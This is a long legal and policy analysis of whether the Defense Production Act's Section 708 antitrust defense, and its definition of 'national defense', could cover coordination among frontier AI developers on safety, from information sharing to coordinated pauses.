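# Whether the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense could cover frontier AI safety coordination

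## What is a Section 708 agreement, and why would AI companies want one?

The U.S. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. The Act lets the President direct private industry for the national defense, for instance by requiring companies to fill certain orders before others. Sometimes the government wants rival companies to work together, but antitrust law, which exists to keep rivals competing, makes that risky for them. Section 708 of the Act lets them make a "voluntary agreement" that the government sponsors and approves. If they are later sued or prosecuted under antitrust law for what they did under the agreement, they have a defense.

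Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, have this kind of problem, or at least believe they do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that competition pushes each of them to spend less time on safety than it would if it could trust the others to do the same. Cooperation could relieve that pressure, but company lawyers know that antitrust enforcers look for cooperation among direct competitors.

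### What antitrust law forbids

The central rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Any contract restrains the people who sign it, so a literal reading would outlaw most commerce. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, and they usually decide what is unreasonable in one of two ways.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Price fixing is the standard example. Courts usually treat agreements among competitors to divide markets or restrict output the same way, because such agreements are rarely harmless. They judge nearly all other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Felstead notes that most American antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason.

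Despite its name, the "rule of reason" does not let a company defend an agreement by showing that it was sensible, all things considered. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled out that defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society, which had 69,000 members, had a code of ethics that barred competitive bidding by forbidding engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The government sued. The Society answered that price competition would tempt engineers to offer cheap and inferior work, and that bad engineering endangers the public.

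The trial court never investigated whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Defendants cannot argue that competition is itself unreasonable, and the Court called the Society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It made no exception for engineers, even though their work often affects public safety.

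If AI developers defended an agreement to slow down by arguing that racing is dangerous, they would be making the same kind of argument as the engineers, and a court would presumably reject it, however good the evidence of danger. Unlike the engineers' rule, which suppressed information about price, an AI safety agreement need not involve prices. The Court also accepted that ethical norms can sometimes regulate and promote competition, and a common safety standard that helps customers compare products might qualify. But a company cannot concede that its agreement reduces competition and then ask the court to approve it because the public is safer.

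The risk is greater because many different parties can bring antitrust cases. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, but only the Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal or state law. Private parties bring most antitrust suits and can ordinarily recover three times their losses. States and private parties could therefore still sue AI companies even if the administration in Washington were friendly to them.

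### Three kinds of safety coordination

How much this should concern an AI developer depends on what it wants to do with its rivals. Felstead lists seven forms of collaboration, from incident sharing to joint pauses. For legal purposes, they fall fairly neatly into three groups.

The mildest form of coordination is sharing information, such as when one company tells another about a safety incident, a near miss, or a technique that makes models behave better. The usual antitrust worry is that these conversations will extend to prices, product plans or launch dates. Courts would probably judge an exchange limited to safety under the rule of reason, and it would have a decent chance of passing.

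Joint testing and common standards go a step further because the companies act together. They might test each other's models, pool computing power for safety research, or agree on how to measure a dangerous capability. OpenAI and Anthropic did some of this in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models, using only those that were already public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may explain why they left out unreleased models, though the companies could also have had ordinary commercial reasons.

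The main difficulty is with limits on development or release, where companies promise each other to do less or to do it later. The best-known version is the coordinated pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in a 2023 proposal. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The other developers are told about the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

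An antitrust lawyer will see competitors agreeing to restrict output, which is close to the core of what the Sherman Act prohibits. The legal result turns on how the companies come to stop. Felstead goes through the four arrangements that Alaga and Schuett considered:

- Each developer pauses on its own, under nothing but public pressure. There is no agreement, so Section 1 has little to attach to.
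- The developers sign a contract to pause together. This runs a considerable risk of per se condemnation.
- Each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere. The effect is much the same as a joint contract, though the auditor's independence gives the companies a better argument for the rule of reason.
- A law or regulation requires the pause. Obeying it violates nothing.

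A court might decline to apply the per se rule to a pausing contract because judges have no experience with such arrangements. But under the rule of reason, the companies would still have to show that the contract benefits competition, and *Professional Engineers* makes it hard to justify the contract by the benefit they care about, which is safety.

The problem now arises with actual model releases as well as hypothetical pauses. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a mid-2026 article, describes how Anthropic first released its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to trusted partners. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Limiting a release is partly meant to delay distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. But if several American companies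 have comparable models, a foreign laboratory needs access to only one of them. The tactic therefore works properly only if the companies coordinate their limits, which could be a per se antitrust violation.

### How real is the obstacle?

Reasonable evidence suggests that antitrust fears change what companies do. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. He testified that the members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their own lawyers' caution as a central reason for the lack of cooperation.

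It seems reasonable to discount that article's account of the legal obstacle somewhat. It came from people who helped develop a legislative exemption, and they acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalry also discourage the companies from cooperating. A company that doesn't want to share its research has good reason to blame legal risk. Felstead, who favors reform, thinks much safety collaboration would survive a legal challenge. The obstacle to information sharing and joint testing may therefore be mostly uncertainty about the law, though the law itself seems to be the obstacle to an agreed limit on development or release.

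The existing remedies fit the first problem better than the second. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration, but an answer often takes months. In December 2024, the Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They could write new ones, but guidelines don't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act ensures that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

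Congress could fill the gap with a new statute. On July 23, 2026, four members introduced a bipartisan bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, that would protect information sharing about serious AI risks and also coordinated delays, provided that the companies notify the Justice Department first. Section 708 is attractive because it is already law. It has no exclusion for limits on output, and its defense applies in federal, state and private antitrust suits.

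### The Act and its voluntary agreements

Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles lapse in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to control wages and prices. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. Title I lets the President require companies to accept certain contracts and perform them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments to expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII contains the definitions and various other powers, including Section 708. Most of the Act will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again, but Section 708 has no expiry date.

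A Section 708 agreement comes about in stages.

1. The President finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to its preparedness programs. The President can delegate this task, but only to officials whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. The government consults industry and other interested groups about a possible agreement. An official acting for the President must first consult the Attorney General and the FTC and obtain the Attorney General's approval.
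3. The participants draft the agreement at meetings that the responsible official or a delegate chairs and that the Attorney General and the FTC chairman, or their delegates, attend. The public gets at least seven days' notice of each meeting and may attend unless the subject justifies closing it. Someone keeps a full transcript.
4. The responsible official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must separately find that no less anticompetitive agreement, and no course without an agreement, could reasonably achieve the purpose. An approved agreement lasts five years, and the same officials can renew it.
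5. The companies carry out the agreement under government supervision, often through a "plan of action", a document that sets out the specific steps they will take. A plan needs the same approvals as the agreement itself.

Section 708 gives companies a defense, which is weaker than immunity. A court would probably dismiss a case against an immune company early. Under Section 708, a plaintiff can still sue, and the company has to raise the defense and prove that it followed the section and the government's rules, that its actions fell within the approved agreement or plan, and that the government authorized and actively supervised the arrangement. Actions taken to draft an agreement can qualify before the agreement is approved. The company loses the defense if its opponent shows that it acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. The Attorney General or the responsible official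 can also change or end an agreement at any time, after which the defense doesn't cover new actions outside any remaining terms.

Joining a Section 708 agreement is voluntary, whereas willfully refusing a priority order under Title I is a crime. This matters for a coordinated pause because a single capable developer could stay out and keep training while the others wait. Section 708's legal defense also covers only agreements that the President initiated, so developers that had already agreed on a safety pact would still have to persuade the government to start the process.

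The government may start this process only for the purpose of national defense. The opening finding must concern a threat to the "national defense", the agreement must "help provide for the national defense", and the later certification and the Attorney General's finding both refer back to that purpose. A company in court has to show that the government approved its agreement in accordance with the section, so a mistake about the purpose could in principle undo its legal defense years later. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro 2023), a Congressional Research Service study, notes that every major power in the Act depends on how the statute defines "national defense". Even if developers agreed on an excellent safety plan and officials wanted to approve it, they could use Section 708 only if preventing harm from frontier AI counts as national defense.

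## Who has proposed using Section 708 for AI safety, and what do they claim?

Hardly anyone has argued in print for using Section 708 for AI safety. The fullest proposal is a single paragraph in a memorandum from July 2024. Felstead, who has since written at least three pieces on antitrust and AI safety, names Section 708 once, as a subject for later research. Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument for or against the idea by December 2026. Anyone who wants to judge the case for it has to piece much of it together from remarks about other parts of the Act.

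### The Institute for Law & AI memorandum

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked how far the U.S. government could go toward licensing frontier AI without a new statute. They considered a regime that would track and license AI chips and the training of frontier models, and license the models' release. They concluded that existing law could not support the whole regime, and reviewed the statutes that might support parts of it.

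They quote Section 708, describe its antitrust defense and suggest that the government could use it to allow safety cooperation that companies have avoided for fear of antitrust enforcement. Their four examples are sharing information about potentially dangerous capabilities, joint safety research, common safety standards, and agreements to pause training runs or set a pace for their growth. They say such cooperation could produce "an effective voluntary pseudo-licensing regime".

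The proposal contains little else. It includes no argument that any of the four examples is national defense, and it omits the findings that the President and the Attorney General must make. It also treats the four examples alike, although an agreement to pause probably needs the legal defense most and is also the hardest to describe as helping to provide for anything.

The memorandum's paragraph on Section 708 seems best read as pointing out an option worth investigating, rather than strongly endorsing it. Although the memorandum places the Act first among its authorities, that ranking covers all of Title VII, and the part already in use was Section 705, which lets the government collect information from companies. Bullock and colleagues also say they chose to include too many authorities rather than too few, and that some would probably face serious legal challenges. They decline to estimate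 any authority's chances in court.

The idea of a pseudo-licensing regime is also in some tension with Bullock and colleagues' view that a president should almost never create a comprehensive licensing program for a transformative technology without Congress. A voluntary agreement that worked like licensing would have much of the same effect. Companies could decline to join, which is an important difference, but the more the agreement achieved, the more easily critics could say that the executive branch had gone around Congress.

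Felstead raises Section 708 in the conclusion of his 2025 paper, where he lists it among the tools that future work could examine, along with Australian and European procedures for exempting whole classes of agreements. In a footnote, he quotes the section and says that the legal defense it provides "may shield" cooperating companies. He does not discuss the meaning of "national defense".

Felstead had an obvious reason to return to the subject in June 2026, after Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), he warned that the features that would make such a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for defecting, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. He suggested new federal guidelines or, preferably, a statute. The article doesn't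 mention Section 708, but this is weak evidence that he thinks the route is closed, since he may not have studied it yet.

### The argument in premises

The reasoning behind the suggestion seems to be this:

1. Frontier AI may threaten national security.
2. The Act defines "national defense" broadly enough to cover protection against that threat.
3. The President decides whether the threat exists.
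4. Therefore, the government can approve a safety agreement among frontier developers under Section 708.

No one has set out the argument in this form. Bullock and colleagues state its conclusion without deriving it. They offer some support for each of the three premises, but mostly while defending other powers in the Act.

The claim that frontier AI may threaten national security is the best supported. In 2024, Bullock and colleagues mostly relied on other people's warnings that models might help terrorists or hostile states acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or carry out devastating cyberattacks. There is now more direct evidence, at least for cyberattacks. Ball and Frazier (2026) report in *Kicking the Tires* that the UK's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Mythos model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people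 about 20 hours. According to Just Security, the U.S. government was worried enough about Mythos and Fable, a more constrained Anthropic model, to put both under export controls for 18 days.

The evidence is weaker for some of the other dangers that safety agreements are supposed to address. Many researchers worry most about losing the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. The bill four members of Congress introduced in July 2026 explicitly lists a substantial loss of oversight among the risks it covers, so companies using it would not need to prove that such a loss threatens national defense. Under Section 708, someone would have to make that argument, and so far no one has made it in any detail.

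Bullock and colleagues defend the second premise, about the breadth of the definition, mainly in a long footnote. They respond there to critics of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required AI companies to report on their most powerful models and apparently relied on Section 705. They argue that the statutory definition is expansive. They add that a White House council had put "safe and/or secure AI" on a list of technologies potentially significant to national security, and that the Defense Department treated AI as critical.

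A federal committee that coordinates the Title I powers has indicated that those powers can be used to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. In their discussion of Title I, Bullock and colleagues write that frontier models may soon pose risks related to all four if the literature on AI risk is right.

The argument about the definition also applies to Section 708, because the same definition governs the whole Act. If protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks is national defense under Title I, it should be national defense under Section 708 as well. The list of important technologies provides less support. It shows that officials think AI matters to national security, but a safety agreement would have to fit one of the particular programs or activities named in the Act's definition.

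Critics of the 2023 order also objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. The memorandum replies that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding the parts. As a precedent, it cites a 2018 government study of the C-17 military aircraft's supply chain, which included more than ten pages on security spending. This answer is reasonable for joint testing but much less so for a coordinated pause, since a company that has stopped training a model isn't carrying out a step in making it. The memorandum itself notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used its power over orders for the traditional purpose of stimulating production rather than preventing or regulating it.

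Section 705 lets the President collect whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and Bullock and colleagues point out that it requires no national emergency. That is a good argument about Section 705, but Section 708 gives the President less freedom because it requires a threat finding and the Attorney General's separate approval. None of these writers argues that a court would accept a threat finding about AI or explains what evidence should support one.

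Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises support opening the process under Section 708, but approval would depend on the particular agreement. An agreement might do little to reduce a real threat to the national defense, or a less restrictive one might work as well. For instance, a pause among American companies might let foreign developers catch up, and an official would have to explain why the pause made the country safer. No one has yet published a draft agreement written for Section 708.

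### The nearest thing to a rejection

In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a system that would give the government first access to new frontier models, and Ball and Frazier argued that the President could not make such a review compulsory. They were not writing about voluntary agreements. They thought the Act was unlikely to authorize compulsory review because vetting a model has little direct connection to "a specific, ongoing national defense effort" or to the country's industrial base. Using Title VII to govern frontier models would also conflict with the "marginal role" that they think Congress intended for it. They describe the title as a mixture of provisions that mostly help officials administer the rest of the Act.

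The point about a specific defense effort is more serious for Section 708. If national defense requires a link to an identifiable defense program, an agreement to share information about dangerous model behavior may not qualify, however dangerous the behavior is. Bullock and colleagues appear to think a close connection to terrorism or cyberattacks would be enough. This disagreement is about the definition of national defense, so it would matter as much to a voluntary arrangement as to a compulsory one.

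The point about Title VII's marginal role seems weaker for Section 708, which exists so that the government can approve agreements among competitors. Ball and Frazier mention this power in passing and don't object to it. Companies also choose whether to take part in these agreements, which is very different from the government forcing them to hand over a model.

They instead propose that each developer voluntarily give its model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before release. If the tests reveal a serious cyber risk, the government's cybersecurity agency could use an existing fund to help likely victims prepare. Each company would deal with the government separately, so there would probably be no agreement among competitors that could violate antitrust law.

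But a company that holds back a model while its rivals release theirs puts only itself at a disadvantage. Just Security points out that several companies might be willing to give the government longer access to unreleased models, but only if they could coordinate. Section 708 could in principle help them do so, with the government involved from the start. Ball and Frazier's proposal is therefore a good substitute for compulsory testing but a poor one for a coordinated delay.

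### Why so few people have taken it up

Antitrust writers have mostly looked for solutions in antitrust law or new legislation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. None of the answers it quotes mentions the Defense Production Act, even though the question describes an agreement that Section 708 might protect.

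Herbert Hovenkamp, a prominent antitrust scholar, prefers formal standard-setting bodies to a bare agreement among competitors to slow down. The Monopoly Problem (2026), published in his newsletter, *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, argues that competitors who agree to limit innovation will choose the most profitable limit, which is unlikely to be the best for the public. Members of a standards body could instead agree not to release products that the body had identified as unsafe, and courts usually judge such bodies under the rule of reason. He allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might overcome the courts' usual hostility to a bare agreement. His worry about competitors' motives would also apply to a Section 708 agreement, although government supervision might limit the damage.

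Practicing lawyers may see more room for cooperation under current law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies can already work together on safety in several ways, with different degrees of protection and oversight. If he is right, many companies would have little reason to seek approval under Section 708 for milder kinds of cooperation, and would consider it mainly for agreements that the easier routes cannot protect.

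Writers who start from the Act have tended to focus on its stronger powers. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, James Baker's 2021 paper for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats the Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI in national security. Bullock and colleagues take from it the idea that the government could claim priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. More recent commentary in Lawfare discusses how far the government can compel a company to accept contracts. Section 708 is not central to the interests of either of these two groups of writers, which may be why neither pays it much attention.

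Speed may be another reason. Just Security points out that researchers may need to work with a rival on a new risk at short notice, which Section 708's procedure would hardly allow. The objection is weaker against an agreement that companies negotiate well in advance and that requires a pause only if a later test fails.

*Professional Engineers* is an obstacle to a safety defense, and one of the Chamber's respondents also doubted that antitrust agencies have the expertise to weigh lost competition against other kinds of benefits. Section 708 differs from ordinary antitrust law because Congress has already decided that national defense can justify an agreement that harms competition. That justification covers only benefits that count as national defense, and the published proposals rely almost entirely on the breadth of the statute's definition to argue that AI safety qualifies.

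## What does the Act mean by "national defense"?

The Act defines national defense in two sentences of Section 702. In the first, Congress wrote that the term "means" programs for:

- military production or construction
- energy production or construction
- military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations
- homeland security
- stockpiling
- space

The first sentence of the definition ends with "any directly related activity". The second, which begins "Such term includes", adds emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Title VI deals with hazards to civilians, and critical infrastructure means systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security.

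### Parsing the two sentences

The words "programs for" apply to the whole list in the first sentence, so a company's work counts as national defense only if it belongs to some organized effort, even if the work is useful for security. The definition doesn't specify whose effort, but in practice officials look for a federal program, at least under Title I. Neenan and Nicastro describe a 2012 executive order that limits the Title I powers to programs the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has approved in writing as promoting the national defense. That limit doesn't apply to Section 708, but an AI safety agreement would presumably be easier to defend if it supported an existing federal program than if the agreement were the whole program.

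"Any directly related activity" loosens this somewhat, since an activity need not amount to a program, but it still has to relate directly to something on the list. "Directly" must exclude some activities, and the most obvious candidates are those that help defense only by making the country richer or its technology better in general.

The second sentence is harder to interpret. Lawyers usually take "means" to introduce a complete definition and "includes" to introduce examples. Congress used both words in Section 702, apparently on purpose: critical infrastructure "means" certain systems and assets, while homeland security "includes" certain efforts against terrorism. One could therefore argue that "includes" in the second sentence leaves the definition of national defense open. It seems more natural to read the sentence as adding two subjects to a closed list, because "such term" refers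 to a term Congress had just defined. On either reading, the phrase "programs for" does not apply to critical infrastructure protection, which may therefore qualify without being part of a program.

### A narrow reading and a broad one

On the narrow reading, an activity is national defense only if it belongs to a listed program, relates directly to one, or falls under one of the two added subjects. On the broad reading, the list shows the kind of thing Congress had in mind, and "directly related" and "includes" extend the term to other work that protects the country in similar ways. Both readings cover missile factories and power plants, but they differ on a plainly serious danger that no listed program addresses.

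Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case for the narrow reading in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Attacking President Biden's 2023 order on AI reporting, Mehra starts from a standard rule of interpretation that when Congress expressly defines a term, the term has only that meaning. Mehra argues that Congress therefore confined national defense to tangible areas such as military operations, energy production and emergency preparedness, rather than leaving it an "open field". Mehra thinks rules about the general harms of AI fall outside those areas.

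The rule about definitions is sound, but it doesn't fully support Mehra's conclusion. The word "tangible" isn't in the definition. Critical infrastructure can be "physical or cyber-based", as Mehra acknowledges, and the Act's definition of "materials" includes technical information that goes with a product. The meaning of critical infrastructure depends on the phrase "national security", which Mehra uses ordinary usage and dictionaries to define quite broadly, as protecting a nation's sovereignty, safety and critical interests from threats. Mehra draws the requirement of tangible needs mostly from how earlier presidents used the Act, which is relevant but weaker evidence than the text.

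Even as Mehra, its most thorough defender, presents it, the narrow reading would not exclude every AI safety agreement. Mehra's brief suggests that the President could lawfully require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also accepts that manufacturers can make voluntary agreements to plan for future crises, although it criticizes other uses of the Act against threats that have not yet emerged.

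Bullock and colleagues are closer to the broad reading, since they call the definition expansive. Other parts of the Act give this reading some support. For example, the definition of "services" refers to "other national defense programs and activities", which suggests that Congress didn't think national defense consisted only of programs.

The wording of Section 708 supports the same conclusion. The President must find a possible direct threat to "the national defense or its preparedness programs", and it seems better to read this phrase as covering threats to whatever the listed programs exist to protect. If national defense meant only the programs themselves, a strict reader could say that a terrorist plot counts only if it endangers the government's counterterrorism work, which is absurd. The words "or its preparedness programs" would also add very little. The broader reading helps with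 the threat finding, but it doesn't add a new subject to the list.

### What the findings and policy in Section 2 add

In Section 2 of the Act, Congress explains why the law exists and how officials should use it. These statements grant no powers, but they can help a court choose between plausible readings of an ambiguous phrase. Both sides of such a dispute can find passages to quote in support.

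Supporters of the broad reading could cite the Act's first finding, which lists "natural or man-caused disasters" alongside military conflicts and terrorism. Mass deaths caused by an AI system would be a man-caused disaster in any ordinary sense. Another finding calls for preparedness programs to respond to "both domestic emergencies and international threats to national defense". The policy statement says officials should use the Act to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks, so Congress wanted prevention as well as production.

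The surrounding text is less helpful to that side. The finding that mentions disasters concerns American industry's ability to supply materials and services and to prepare for and respond to such events. Much of the rest of Section 2 also concerns industrial capacity, including stockpiles, energy supplies, small subcontractors, and spreading factories out so that an enemy can't destroy them together. Congress also asked officials to give "due consideration" to promoting competition when they carry out plans under the Act. That instruction doesn't forbid agreements among competitors, which Section 708 expressly allows, but it is awkward for anyone proposing that the largest AI companies slow down together.

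Overall, Section 2 seems to slightly favor the narrow reading. It supports using the Act against disasters, including those that people cause, but mainly through what industry can supply or do. Companies that share test results or methods for securing a model are supplying something, but it is much harder to say what they supply by agreeing not to train a model.

The findings in Section 2 can't narrow the definition of national defense in Section 702. One finding refers to protecting critical infrastructure "under emergency conditions", but Congress left those words out when it added critical infrastructure protection to the definition. A court should follow the definition where the two sections differ.

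### How the definition grew

Neenan and Nicastro report that the 1950 definition of national defense covered whatever the military and the Atomic Energy Commission did, together with the work of any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense". This definition was circular, and it depended on which agency was acting rather than on the subject. Congress replaced it with a list in 1953 and has lengthened the list several times since. The table mostly follows the amendment notes to *50 U.S.C. § 4552* (2021), where Section 702 appears in the U.S. Code.

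| Year | Law | Main change to the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | P.L. 83-95 | Added construction, military assistance to foreign nations, and stockpiling |
| 1970 | P.L. 91-379 | Added space |
| 1992 | P.L. 102-558 | Rewrote all the Act's definitions; probably the source of the current reference to energy |
| 1994 | P.L. 103-337 | Added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act |
| 2003 | P.L. 108-195 | Added critical infrastructure protection and restoration |
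| 2009 | P.L. 111-67 | Added homeland security, and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations |

It is uncertain when energy was added to the definition. Mehra puts it in 1980, after the oil crises of the 1970s, but the notes in the U.S. Code record no amendment to the definition that year. Mehra may be thinking of a separate provision, now Section 106, that designates energy as a "strategic and critical material".

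Neenan and Nicastro call the overall change a "substantial expansion", and in most respects it was, because Congress widened the range of subjects covered. But Congress also made the required connection to those subjects somewhat tighter. The old definition could reach any agency with a substantial concern for defense, even an indirect one, whereas today an activity outside the list must be directly related to something on it.

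The 2003 amendment is probably the most important one for AI. Senator Bob Bennett of Utah proposed it in the Senate Banking Committee, which adopted it without dissent. Government Executive's *Senate banking panel speeds defense production bill to floor* (2003) described the amendment's purpose as giving priority to work such as rebuilding power plants and transport facilities after a terrorist attack. But the enacted text covers protection as well as restoration, and it doesn't require that terrorists cause the damage. Courts usually apply the words Congress enacted even when they reach beyond the problem that prompted them, so the amendment's original purpose is not a strong reason to read it narrowly.

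### The pending bill

Congress may soon expand the definition again. Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio and four colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, on February 25, 2026. The bill would add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" and emergency preparedness under Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, which deals with declared public health emergencies, but it would not add AI.

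AI appears elsewhere in the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body that now mainly reports on the use of Title I. The subcommittee would study how new technologies affect activities essential to national defense, and how industry and agencies could use those technologies to improve efficiency, encourage innovation and fill gaps in supply. It would consider six fields, including AI, when choosing which technologies to cover. The subcommittee would give officials a place to discuss AI under the Act, but creating it wouldn't make AI safety part of national defense, and its stated tasks have more to do with using AI than with restraining it.

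The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on April 15. In June, Davidson also filed its text as an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to try to attach it to the annual defense bill. The Senate had no companion bill by mid-August, and H.R. 7688 had not become law by early December.

### Does Congress have to name a subject?

This history suggests an argument against using Section 708 for AI safety. When Congress wanted the Act to cover space, disaster preparedness, critical infrastructure or homeland security, it amended the definition. It hasn't done so for AI. The drafters of H.R. 7688 clearly had AI in mind, since they put it in the subcommittee's remit, but they left it out of the definition. Members also propose separate bills when they want the Act used for something new. The Congressional Record index for 2026 lists one each on housing, medical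 articles and skilled labor.

The argument has some force, because the amendments would be hard to explain if national defense had always covered whatever a president considered important to the country's safety. Section headings in the *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003* also support it, though they are weak evidence. Congress headed its change to the information-gathering power a "clarification" but didn't use that word in the heading of the next section, on critical infrastructure, perhaps because it saw that section as new coverage.

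But this argument is weaker than it seems, because the definition mostly lists purposes and fields of activity, not technologies. Congress didn't name missiles, aircraft or computer chips either, and nobody thinks that this puts them outside the Act. It left that to the President, who can designate any technology "essential to the national defense" as a critical technology. This power explains why the definition doesn't need to mention AI, though designating AI wouldn't make every agreement about it a matter of national defense. The absence of a purpose such as "public safety" or "the safe development of technology" is stronger evidence that the definition doesn't cover safety coordination.

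Adding a subject to the definition also doesn't prove that the Act previously excluded it. The definition had no separate entry for public health, for example, yet both the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act extensively during the COVID-19 pandemic. Neenan and Nicastro cite a count by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of at least 73 uses of Title I for the pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021. In 2021, Congress provided $10 billion for using the Act against the pandemic. H.R. 7688 probably doesn't mean that Congress had been paying for something the Act didn't allow. The bill would more likely confirm the authority for some of what the government was already doing, although the Congressional Research Service thinks it could also widen what the Act allows.

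Items on the existing list also overlap. Protecting a power plant from terrorists could count as homeland security or critical infrastructure protection, and sometimes as emergency preparedness, so Congress evidently accepts some redundancy. H.R. 7688 is also only a bill, and courts give little weight to proposals that Congress hasn't passed. Congress can fail to pass a proposal because members oppose it, think the law already covers it, or never considered it.

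A fair conclusion is that a safety agreement must serve a purpose that Congress has listed, but that Congress doesn't have to list AI.

### Has the term become too elastic?

Many critics think presidents can already fit almost anything into the definition. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) writes that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The R Street Institute, another free-market group, argues that the term's ambiguity gives the President "almost limitless opportunity" to invoke the Act.

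After Biden's 2023 order, the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, applied this criticism to AI in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. It argued that the Congress of 1950 almost certainly didn't mean to give presidents licensing power over new technologies. It asked Congress to define the permitted uses more narrowly and to require congressional approval for new interpretations. It also disputed that AI had been shown to be vital to national defense, a position that is harder to defend now that AI models can carry out long cyberattacks.

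Some critics want a stronger Act. *Defense Production Act 1950 2020*, a paper in the U.S. Army War College's collection, argues that the wider scope has turned the law into a "panacea" for national emergencies and weakened its ability to prepare the country for war. It suggests removing emergency preparedness from the definition.

Defenders can answer that Congress chose this breadth. *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber, 2026) makes the point in its title. Section 2 of the Act says that the country should rely on renewable energy to increase domestic energy supplies "to the maximum extent possible". Presidents of both parties have used the energy part of the definition for their own priorities. Biden invoked the Act for clean energy technologies. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that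 in October 2026 President Trump formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defense. The definition lists energy production, so neither president had to stretch the term to cover it.

Other uses of the Act did stretch the definition. In 2022, Biden invoked the Act to speed up the production of infant formula after a major plant closed. Mehra argues that this shortage, like the closure of meat plants during the pandemic, affected one sector and had no wider consequences for defense. Infant formula is also clearly harder than oil to fit into the definition's list.

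Defenders can also point out that Congress has reauthorized parts of the Act at least 53 times without ever cutting the definition back to its military core. This is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, because many of the reauthorizations were short extensions to keep the Act from lapsing. H.R. 7688 is more revealing because it would widen the definition while limiting the main Title I powers to declared emergencies and disasters, which partly answers the critics. Its drafters seem more worried about what presidents can do with the Act than about how many subjects it covers.

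The critics' complaints also support the case for using Section 708, because people who ask Congress to narrow a definition are usually conceding that it is broad now. Of these critics, only Mehra argues in detail that the existing words are already narrow, and Mehra's reading still includes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Past practice is a less reliable guide than the text, however. A president was able to use the Act loosely for infant formula, but a court might not accept an equally loose reading from an AI company defending an antitrust suit. The company would be much safer if the government had tied the agreement to a particular item in the definition rather than to the general importance of AI to national security.

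## Which part of the definition could frontier AI safety fit?

Four items in the definition could plausibly cover some AI safety work: critical infrastructure protection, emergency preparedness, homeland security and military production. Critical infrastructure protection is the most promising and military production the least. An official could rely on more than one of them to approve an agreement.

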